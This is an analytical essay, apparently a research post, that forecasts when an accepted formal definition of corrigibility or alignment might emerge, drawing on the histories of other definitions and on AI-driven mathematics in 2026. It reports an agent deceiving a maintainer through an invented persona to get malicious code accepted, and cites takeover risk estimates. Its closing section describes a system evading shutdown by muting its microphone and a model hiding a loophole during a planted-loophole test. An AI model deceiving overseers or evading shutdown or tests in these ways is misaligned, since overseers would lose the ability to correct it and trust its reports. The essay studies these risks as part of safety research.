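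**Actual causation** concerns what caused a particular event, such as one crash, rather than what causes crashes in general. Lawyers test for it by asking whether the event would have happened anyway. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a standard case where this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw was the cause, even though Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

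In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl allowed the lawyers' test to be applied under certain imagined conditions, such as Billy not throwing. They tightened the conditions in 2005 after a counterexample. In 2015, after more counterexamples, Halpern allowed only conditions that hold some facts as they actually were. For example, Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole.

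The revisions continued. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, compared twelve candidate definitions and recommended one. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther proposed seven definitions between 2020 and 2025. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, proved that the latest of these seven is equivalent to one from 2024 that Andreas and Günther had presented as a competing kind of account. He also showed that they had changed their minds about the right verdict on several test cases. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) adds a more general definition, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that some researchers now argue for having several definitions.

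### What went with speed

Five conditions might shorten the wait for an accepted formal definition. The table records whether each condition held from the narrow start or, if it began later, the year it began.

| History | Years | Practical need | Tools at hand | Stronger goal proved impossible | Active community | Agreed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in scheduling | 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
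| Agreement: faults | 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Agreement: timing | 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Computability | 8 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Secure encryption | 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Privacy in statistics | 29 | yes | 1982 | 2003 | 1997 | yes |
| Random sequences | 47 | no | 1936 | 1930s | not 1939–1963 | no |
| Fairness in decisions | over 15 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

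Practical need alone did little to speed up a definition. Statistical offices, courts and programmers urgently needed definitions and waited decades for them, while theorists defined computability and zero knowledge without any engineer asking them to. Need seems to help when the people who write definitions know about it, as they did when NASA paid for research on flight computers. Rogaway thinks the definition of authenticated encryption might have come ten or even twenty years earlier if theorists had looked at what practitioners were already trying to do.

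Mathematical tools were necessary but not enough. Nobody could have written Martin-Löf's definition of randomness before computable functions were formally defined in 1936, and it still took another thirty years. In encryption, the founders of the modern theory already had the tools they needed. According to Rogaway, they belonged to a community that had just mastered NP-completeness and was used to thinking in reductions and polynomial time.

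Impossibility proofs were followed by accepted definitions in distributed computing and privacy, but not in fairness. The proof about asynchronous systems led to a lasting timing model within five years, and Dinur and Nissim's attack came three years before differential privacy. Darlington's 1971 proof that the criteria for fair tests conflict did not lead to an agreed definition, and neither has its rediscovery in 2016. Nearly everyone in the first two fields could accept the same weaker goal, while people working on fairness could not agree on which criterion to give up.

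This leaves the last two columns, on community and purpose. All five histories that had an active community and an agreed purpose from the start finished within 8 years, and the three that lacked one or both took longer. Memory models fit this pattern. Su and Colvin report that researchers have settled on a model for Intel's x86 processors, after rejecting an earlier one that did not match the chips. Its one purpose is to describe what the hardware does, and anyone can test it by running small programs. A model for a programming language has to meet the needs of both programmers, who want firm guarantees, and compiler writers, who want freedom to optimise. Actual causation also fits, since its researchers disagree even about the test cases.

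The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two columns were picked from five after the outcomes were known. If three of the eight histories were marked at random as lacking something, the chance of matching the three slow ones exactly would be 1 in 56, but that figure doesn't account for how the columns were picked. The pattern is also partly circular, because a narrow start is often the year in which people agreed on what they wanted. Measuring from the broad starts avoids this circularity. By that measure, computability, randomness, encryption and privacy took a total of 147 years, and for about two thirds of that time either hardly anyone was working on a definition or the question had not yet taken its final form. Once people were working on an agreed question, it usually took them around a decade.

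### Whether broken drafts predict the wait

Among the seven finished histories, those with more broken drafts tended to take longer. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, is about 0.7 with broad starts and 0.9 with narrow ones.

A link between the number of years and the number of drafts is little use for a forecast, because a long wait leaves more time for drafts to break. A forecaster would need to tell from the drafts so far how much longer the wait will be, and the count is not a consistent guide to that. All three broken drafts of a definition of random sequences had appeared by 1940, 26 years before the lasting definition. Computability had one broken draft in 1934, two years before its lasting definition. Fair decisions have had one in sixty years, because researchers who disagree about the purpose of a definition tend to propose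 rivals instead of repairing each other's. A low count can mean that a problem is easy, that few people are working on it, or that they want different things from a definition.

### Famous successes and forgotten failures

All these cases are ones that people remember, which may bias the times. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's study for the research group AI Impacts, faced the same problem. It applied the Kaplan–Meier method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found, in data up to 2020, that half remained open after about 117 years. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which makes waits look too short, and more likely to notice an especially hard one, which makes them look too long.

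Both biases apply to definitions. Many concepts get a workable definition in the paper that introduces them, as zero knowledge nearly did, so nobody writes a history of how long the definition took. Other definitions are never adopted. Rogaway writes that definitions "emerge, change, and die out far more often than people imagine", and a concept whose definitions have all died out leaves little record.

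Suppose the eight histories omit some concepts that have already waited longer than any of the finished ones and still have no definition. With narrow starts, adding two such concepts would leave the median at 8 years, but adding three would raise it to 29. With broad starts, adding three would raise it from 29 to 36 years. Adding seven, one for each success, would leave more than half of all cases unfinished, so there would be no median.

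## What the record suggests for the date of alignment definitions

The forecast dates a definition by its documented acceptance among specialists, which can be checked later, because nobody can tell in the year a definition appears whether it will last. It covers both an accepted definition of one part of alignment, such as corrigibility, and an accepted definition of alignment as a whole.

A forecast of acceptance also covers the case where the right definition is already in print. In the seven finished histories, the lasting definition was accepted a median of 11 years after it was published. In 1988, twelve years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, the lasting definition of secure encryption had been in print for four years, but the textbook that shows its acceptance did not appear for another seven. The lasting definition of corrigibility could likewise be in print now but not yet accepted.

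Counting from 2014 for both events, 12 years have passed. The count could also reasonably start in 2015, when the paper that set out the five requirements for corrigibility appeared, or in 1960, when Wiener gave his warning. Another reasonable start is 2008, when Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would try to protect itself, which is the worry behind corrigibility.

### Counting from the histories

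One method is to take the concepts that still had no accepted definition after 12 years and count how many got one soon afterwards. With the most reasonable starting dates (1917 for computability, 1976 for encryption and 1966 for both kinds of fairness), acceptance took 5, 19, 20, 24, 31, 32 and 68 years, and over 60 for fair decisions. Seven of the eight concepts therefore still had no accepted definition after 12 years.

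1. In the next 5 years, up to year 17, none of the seven finished.
2. In the next 10 years, up to year 22, encryption and fairness in scheduling finished. That is 2/7, or 29%.
3. In the next 20 years, up to year 32, the timing model, computability and privacy finished too. That is 5/7, or 71%.

The broad and narrow starting dates give different answers. With narrow starts, fair decisions leave the group at 15 years.

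| Starting dates | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Most reasonable | 0% | 29% | 71% |
| Broad | 0% | 14% | 43% |

The method treats alignment as a random draw from the same pool as these histories, and seven cases is a very small sample. Acceptance by 2031 is still possible despite the zeros. If the true chance were 35%, a sample of seven would still contain no finishes about one time in twenty. The usual 95% interval around 2/7 runs from 4% to 71%. Starting the clock in 2015 instead of 2014 lowers the 20-year figure from 71% to 57%, because privacy, which took 32 years, then falls just outside the window.

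Even a count of seven overstates the evidence, because the two histories of agreement share people and ideas. If each of the six concepts counts once, five still had no accepted definition after 12 years, and the 10-year and 20-year figures become 1/5 and 3/5. The figures would also fall if the record omits concepts that never got a definition. Adding three such concepts to the original seven cases would lower the 10-year figure from 2/7 to 2/10 and the 20-year figure from 5/7 to 5/10.

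### Using only the elapsed time

The second method ignores the histories. Suppose that a wait has lasted t years and that today is equally likely to fall at any point between its beginning and its end. The wait lasts more than h further years only if today falls within the first t/(t + h) of it, which has probability t/(t + h). So the chance that it ends within h years is

h/(t + h).

| Start | Years elapsed | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
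|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 11 | 5/16 = 31% | 48% | 65% |
| 2014 | 12 | 5/17 = 29% | 45% | 63% |
| 2008 | 18 | 5/23 = 22% | 36% | 53% |
| 1960 | 66 | 5/71 = 7% | 13% | 23% |

Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same numbers. If n trials have all failed, the rule puts the chance of at least one success in the next k trials at k/(n + k + 1). Treating each year as a trial gives 5/18, or 28%, for five years from a 2014 start, and treating each month as a trial gives 60/205, or 29%. The length of a trial is arbitrary, so it should not affect the result. Sevilla and Erdil, in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, discuss the problems with naively applying the rule to spans of time and suggest a correction.

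The rule assumes that the wait will eventually end and that its length so far is the only useful information about it. Both assumptions are doubtful. The rule also gives a higher probability when the chosen start date is later. Someone who decided that the real question about alignment took shape only in 2022 would get a 5/9 chance, or 56%, that the wait ends within five years, so it is important to choose the start date before calculating the probability.

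Seven of the concepts still had no accepted formal definition after 12 years, and they provide a rough test of the rule. It predicts that about two of them would get one within the next 5 years, three within 10 and four within 20. The actual numbers were none, two and five. That is a fair match for so crude a rule, though it predicted too many definitions in the first few years.

At least one part of alignment is more likely to get an accepted definition than corrigibility alone. Suppose that corrigibility, power-seeking, reward hacking and deception each had a 29% chance of getting one by the end of 2031. If the four were independent, the chance that at least one would get a definition would be 1 − (12/17)⁴, or 75%. If a single obstacle blocked all four, the chance would be 29%. The four share many researchers and much of their mathematics, so the lower half of that range seems more likely.

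### Mathematical conjectures

The sample of conjectures is much larger than the sample of definitions. Bergal suggests using conjectures as a guide to open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those problems resemble ones in mathematics. That study's half-life of 117 years, which its summary rounds to about 100, implies that an open conjecture has about a 3% chance of being resolved in any five years and an 11% chance in any twenty.

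An older study, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), also arrived at 100 years, but for a different quantity. It used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them solved, and estimated that an unsolved conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year. At that rate, the average wait is 100 years, but half of conjectures would be solved within 69. The chance of a solution is 5% within five years and 18% within twenty.

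Hisano and Sornette put the chance of a solution to the P versus NP problem by 2024 at 41%. That matches 1 − e^(−0.53), the chance of solving a new conjecture within 53 years at a constant rate of 1% a year, counted from 1971, when the problem was posed. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was 11%. A forecast for alignment could make the same mistake by using the typical wait from the table and ignoring the 12 years that have already passed.

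They had little confidence in their estimate, because their list probably missed many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades, and because the number of mathematicians had grown so much that a constant rate made little sense. In 2026 the rate changed abruptly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) describes how OpenAI released 722 papers in October on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen. The full solutions cover about 6% of the 4,000 problems, and solving that share at Bergal's rate would have taken ten years. The two sets of problems differ, so the comparison is rough.

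*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

No single half-life describes conjectures any more, and even the old one was a poor guide to definitions. A conjecture is already an exact statement that a proof can settle, whereas defining alignment is closer to finding the right question. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) remarks that anyone can generate open problems, but that the vast majority are not worth attention. Similarly, it is easy to write another definition but hard to find one that other people want to use. The definitions in the table nevertheless won acceptance sooner than the typical conjecture was settled,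 perhaps because a good definition need not involve a difficult proof. The histories of these definitions are the better comparison class, although there are few of them.

### Fast like encryption or stuck like fairness

The concepts that quickly gained accepted formal definitions had an active community and an agreed purpose from the narrow start, and the slow ones lacked at least one of these. Pooling the histories hides this difference.

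There is a good case that alignment belongs with the fast group. The flight-computer engineers at SRI found their definition after a faulty clock exposed their assumptions, and AI developers now have many failures to learn from. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project and invented a second persona to persuade the maintainer to accept it, an example Paul Christiano gives in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Theorists are also bringing tools from other fields. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the textbook on differential privacy with Dwork, taught a graduate course in autumn 2026 whose outline, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, includes calibration, the off-switch game and interactive verification. Interactive verification is the study of how a weak verifier can check the claims of a much more powerful prover, a situation close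 to that of a person supervising a more capable system. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson started a course on alignment theory at the University of Texas around the same time. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he urges mathematicians and theorists to press AI companies on alignment.

If alignment is like the fast histories, specialists should accept a definition in the 2030s. Three of the five concepts (encryption, computability and the timing model) still had no accepted definition 12 years after their narrow starts. Specialists accepted their definitions 7, 8 and 12 years after that point. Counted from 2026, the same intervals would put acceptance for alignment in 2033, 2034 or 2038.

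However, all five fast histories had their lasting definition within eight years, and alignment, counted from 2014, passed that mark in 2022. Alignment therefore fits this group only if its lasting definition is already in print or the count should start later. Some parts of alignment may already have a lasting definition. Turner and colleagues' 2021 definition of power, for example, has held up so far. This seems less likely for corrigibility, because utility indifference and the off-switch game both have known faults.

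The case for fairness begins with whose wishes count. Suppose three people rank three policies for an AI system. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy the system follows, a majority would prefer another. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, every method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking violates at least one of a few mild conditions, such as having no dictator. Arrow's theorem is in the first part of Roth's syllabus, next to John Harsanyi's way around it, which is to add up how strongly people want things instead of using only their rankings. But that requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes, and people disagree about how to do this. Causal definitions of fairness have a similar problem, because they avoid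 the conflict between criteria only for people who already agree about the causes.

If alignment is like fairness, it may never have a single accepted definition. There would still be many exact definitions, just as versions of all three families of fairness criteria existed within ten years of Cleary's first one. The open question would be which definition to require of which system, and regulators or courts could start on that now.

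The two comparisons seem to fit different parts of the problem. Corrigibility concerns one system and the people entitled to correct it, and most researchers agree on roughly what they want from it. Alignment as a whole can't avoid the question of whose wishes count. Suppose, then, that corrigibility has an even chance of resembling the fast histories and that the whole has one chance in four. Two of the three fast histories that were still waiting after 12 years finished within the next ten. If a problem that resembles fairness has no chance at all, the probability of acceptance by the end of 2036 is

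- 1/2 × 2/3 = 33% for corrigibility, and
- 1/4 × 2/3 = 17% for alignment as a whole.

Zero may be too low for fair decisions. After 60 years, the elapsed-time rule gives them a 10/70 chance within ten years, which raises the results to 40% and 27%. The weights of one half and one quarter are judgements that readers can replace. There is less evidence for 2031. None of these three fast histories finished within five years of that point, and the elapsed-time rule, which gives 29%, has overestimated the chances over that span in the past. A chance near 10% for corrigibility, and lower for the whole, seems about right.

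### Whether advanced AI will come first

These dates matter mainly relative to when very capable AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

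Christiano expects much faster progress. He helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on human ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he stresses that he speaks for himself. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview with Patel a week later (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third if developers do not slow down, and the risk of a takeover in that year at closer to 10% than to 1%.

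The table shows the chance of an accepted definition by each of these dates, using the 2014 start and the most reasonable dates for the histories. It does not adjust for alignment's resemblance to fairness, so the chances are on the high side for alignment as a whole.

| By the end of | Forecast for AI | Elapsed-time rule | Histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Christiano: 1/3 chance of superintelligence | 1/13 = 8% | 0 of 7 |
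| 2029 | Christiano: high risk of takeover | 3/15 = 20% | 0 of 7 |
| 2039 | Panel: 25% chance of AGI, if it comes by 2100 | 13/25 = 52% | 3 of 7 |
| 2050 | Panel: 50% chance, on the same condition | 24/36 = 67% | 5 of 7 |

Corrigibility would probably have an accepted definition before AGI arrives if the panel's median date is right, but almost certainly not if Christiano's dates are. The panel answered before the autumn's wave of mathematical results, which helped change Christiano's mind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Two other forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026). The panel's dates may therefore be too late, but Christiano's are far from a consensus.

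Christiano's hopes for controlling superintelligence do not depend on people first agreeing on a definition of alignment. According to Patel's summary, he expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will work out the solution themselves.

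## Whether AI research could shorten the wait

The forecast of roughly a one-in-three chance that corrigibility will have an accepted definition by the end of 2036 assumes that people keep making definitions at the old pace. That pace may change, because AI systems now do much of the work of mathematics. How much it changes depends on which parts of the work a program can check, because in those parts an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that succeed.

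| Step | Example | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a definition is missing | Authenticated encryption, 2000 | Nothing |
| Proposing one | Martin-Löf turns statistical tests into a definition of randomness | That the wording is exact |
| Finding counterexamples | Ville's one-sided sequence | That the example meets the definition, but not that it ought to fail |
| Proving equivalences | Church and Kleene match two classes of functions | The whole proof, once both definitions are in a formal language |
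| Building on the definition | Proofs that new encryption schemes are secure | The proofs, but not whether the theorems matter |
| Winning acceptance | Turing's analysis persuades Gödel | Nothing |

### Proofs and counterexamples

AI made its largest advances of 2026 in the steps that a program can check. djbinder calls the best systems superhuman at solving open math problems, about a year and a half after AI matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Theoretical computer science, which produced most of the definitions in the histories above, changed as quickly. When OpenAI released its 722 papers in October, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that, if the proofs held up, the field had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that none of the results brought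 the field closer to settling P versus NP.

Later that month AI overturned an assumption that specialists had relied on for 27 years. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of n on–off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that for some fixed c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent is at most a constant times

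n × (log log n)/√(log n).

The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the algorithm runs in less than 2ᶜⁿ time, however small c is. Anthropic released its own refutation, which its model had found ten days earlier without human input. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that two researchers had posted simpler proofs by 28 October.

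Showing that a draft definition fails usually takes a counterexample, so it matters whether AI is good at finding them. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed in August that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved up to then had been solved with counterexamples. He also warned that it is hard to say exactly what counts as one. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some N is a sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the claim that beyond every N lies an odd number that is not such a sum, yet nobody would call his theorem a counterexample. OpenAI's October release did not fit the pattern, as Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among its 372 results, most of which were general proofs. AI seems to be good at both proofs and counterexamples, and testing a definition requires both.

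A program can refute a conjecture by confirming that one object violates it. To refute a definition, however, someone has to show both that an object meets it and that the informal idea excludes that object. A modern program could check Ville's proof that his sequence passed every selection rule, but von Mises accepted that proof and still kept his axioms.

### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

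OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a small program check every step of an argument. The program confirms that the steps prove the theorem as written, but it cannot check whether that is the theorem someone meant to prove. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0 and 2 − 3 + 3 is 3. Someone who translates a statement about subtraction without knowing this can end up with a correct proof of a different statement.

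Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the Lean files for the two refutations with the papers. OpenAI's file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper gives, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Both files also measure time on a theoretical machine, while the papers describe an ordinary computer. In November, Carlos Toledo, an outside researcher, reported checks that connect the two, though some steps were still in prose. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Toledo writes that the match between Lean's version of the hypothesis and the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". Kleene made the same point about computability in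 1952.

None of this casts much doubt on the refutations, because specialists had long agreed on what 3-SAT and running time mean. A short statement built from accepted definitions is hard to get wrong. Leech and colleagues cite, for example, an October result about the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function that was already in Lean's standard library.

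Loosely stated questions cause more trouble. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each for his online list, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The website Left to Solve invites people to have their AI agents try any of 45,232 open problems, and press reports in December credited it with 2,616 solutions. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that thousands of submissions that passed the mechanical check need a further ruling, and that many turned out to answer the wrong question.

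Security definitions are also laborious to translate, because they involve "efficient" programs and small probabilities. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses a classic one-formula proof about randomised algorithms. One step needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be below 1. With k = 2 this fails when n is 2, 3 or 4, so the Lean proof needs a separate argument for short inputs, which people skip on paper. Another step relies on the fact that running a polynomial-time program several times and combining the answers still takes polynomial time. Fortnow had thought this too obvious to mention, but found it very complicated to express in Lean. This obstacle may not last, since OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a major result of this kind before his post appeared.

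Someone who translates corrigibility ("lets its developers correct it") into Lean has to decide what counts as correction, who counts as a developer and which side effects matter. Those decisions are the definition, whereas a translator of an Erdős problem can compare the formal version with a sentence that mathematicians already more or less understand.

### Noticing and proposing

Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a theorem of his own that was easy to write down and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. The language those definitions introduced later appeared in a 700-page book, and one of them helped Bessis settle a well-known conjecture. He complains that mathematicians gave him credit for settling the conjecture but hardly any for the definitions,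 which by the profession's unwritten rules are "worth zero points". If he is right, people who choose targets for AI by what mathematicians admire will choose theorems. The year's celebrated results did mostly answer questions that people had already posed.

Even a major result may rest mostly on existing ideas. The October paper on the zeta function introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers such as primes. But Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

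Another difficulty is the lack of feedback. A model can verify a proof with a proof checker or time a program to see whether it runs faster, but it has no comparable test for a proposed definition of alignment.

An AI system may also use concepts that don't suit people. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh compares his own solution to a competition problem about two whole numbers, a and b, with one by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. He worked with remainders on division by a prime, as number theorists usually do, because most of school algebra still applies to them. AlphaProof worked with remainders on division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime, and so did in one step what he had done separately for each prime.

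An older case went further. A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of an object, that one can combine and undo, and textbooks define it by three or four simple rules. In 1993 William McCune used a theorem-proving program to show that a single equation is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

The equivalence is beyond doubt, but Venkatesh says he could never use the definition in his course. He quotes Edward Huntington, who studied such systems of rules in the early twentieth century and held that choosing one definition over another is "a matter of human volition".

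Venkatesh also gives a reason to think that AI could lengthen the wait. People invent concepts partly to save effort, and a machine that does the work removes that motive. He once built an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative, and says he would not have bothered if a machine could have told him. On another project, he and two colleagues worked out much of a theory before defining its main object. They could work from examples and a list of expected properties, but outsiders could not follow, so they wrote five axioms. AI developers similarly have many examples of good and bad behaviour but no axioms. If AI makes testing against examples easy enough, fewer people may see a need for a definition, much as Kolmogorov's axioms let probabilists do without a definition of a random sequence for a quarter of a century.

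### How much time faster testing could save

The best reason for optimism is that draft definitions have often lasted for years before anyone found their flaws. Herbrand's condition and the first Java memory model each lasted three years, and the requirement that encryption be hard to invert lasted six. An AI system that found such flaws within days would let work on the next draft start sooner. Three of the histories divide clearly enough to show how much this could matter.

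| | Years under drafts that later broke | Other years before the lasting definition | Years from definition to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability, 1928–1948 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Secure encryption, 1976–1995 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Random sequences, 1919–1987 | 20 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 29 | 34 | 44 |

Flawed draft definitions account for 29 of the 107 years, or just over a quarter. Catching the flaws sooner would have saved at most that much time, since people learned from the drafts in the meantime, and Gödel built his definition by repairing Herbrand's.

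If AI removed this quarter of the wait and changed nothing else, ten calendar years would cover what used to take between thirteen and fourteen. Of the seven histories that were still waiting for acceptance after 12 years, two finished within the next ten years and three within the next thirteen, so the pooled chance for 2036 would rise from 29% to 43%. The figure for 2031 would stay at zero out of seven, although encryption would miss the cutoff by only a few months. This would be a worthwhile gain, but AI would have to shorten the times in the other two columns as well to transform the forecast.

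### Acceptance and the STOC rules

Acceptance took the largest share of the time, 44 years. Specialists have to read a definition, use it and come to trust it, and there are signs that their attention is becoming the scarce resource. STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. Its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and the public list it posted has 1,665. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note of August 2026, finds that the number of new mathematics papers has doubled in under a year in some areas, but that the value of the extra work is hard to judge.

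In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says that authors can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares about it. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. The committee therefore adopted several rules, which it calls experiments:

- All authors must be human, and nobody may put their name to more than five submissions.
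- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- An author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose it.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This would have seemed perverse a few years ago, when anyone who had solved a hard problem almost certainly understood it, but now the committee has to test for understanding separately.

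The rules concern theorems, so they are only indirect evidence about definitions. But a definition depends even more on understanding, because specialists can hardly judge whether it fits an idea without grasping both, whereas they can use a theorem without following its proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof. When he began to present it, his supervisor asked for the intuition instead, and he "had nothing".

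AI may relieve the shortage it causes. Fortnow notes that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI system for help, and he finds that Claude writes papers up better than the model behind OpenAI's release. Specialists also simplified the 3-SAT algorithm quickly, which shows that they can absorb a result within days if they care enough about it. Aaronson expects that people could do many new things with OpenAI's 372 results once the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas, unless they were happy to leave the understanding to AI models too. Leaving it to the models might do little harm for most theorems, but with a definition of alignment, people would be trusting the models about what it means for a model to be safe.

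### When the searcher is the system under test

According to Anthropic's paper, AI models wrote its Lean proof and other copies of the same models reviewed it. This matters little for 3-SAT, because Lean checks the steps and a model has no stake in the answer. It would matter for a definition of corrigibility, because copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. A model that had picked up a goal of its own in training would also have a reason to favour a definition it could meet without giving up that goal.

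How much people would have to trust an AI model depends on what it reports. Suppose a draft definition calls a system corrigible if it obeys every shutdown command that reaches it. A system that turns off its own microphone so that no command reaches it would satisfy this definition. If a model points this out, anyone can check the example in a minute, whatever the model's motives. AI can therefore safely speed up the search for flaws in draft definitions even if nobody trusts it. But if the model searches for a month and reports no flaw, that result is only as reliable as the model's effort and honesty, and specialists would need to rely on such a report before accepting the definition.

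Developers could give the same draft to models from rival companies, which are less likely to share a motive. They could also plant known loopholes in other drafts and count how many the model reports. A high score would show that the model can find such loopholes, but a model that recognised the test could report every planted one and omit the one it meant to use.
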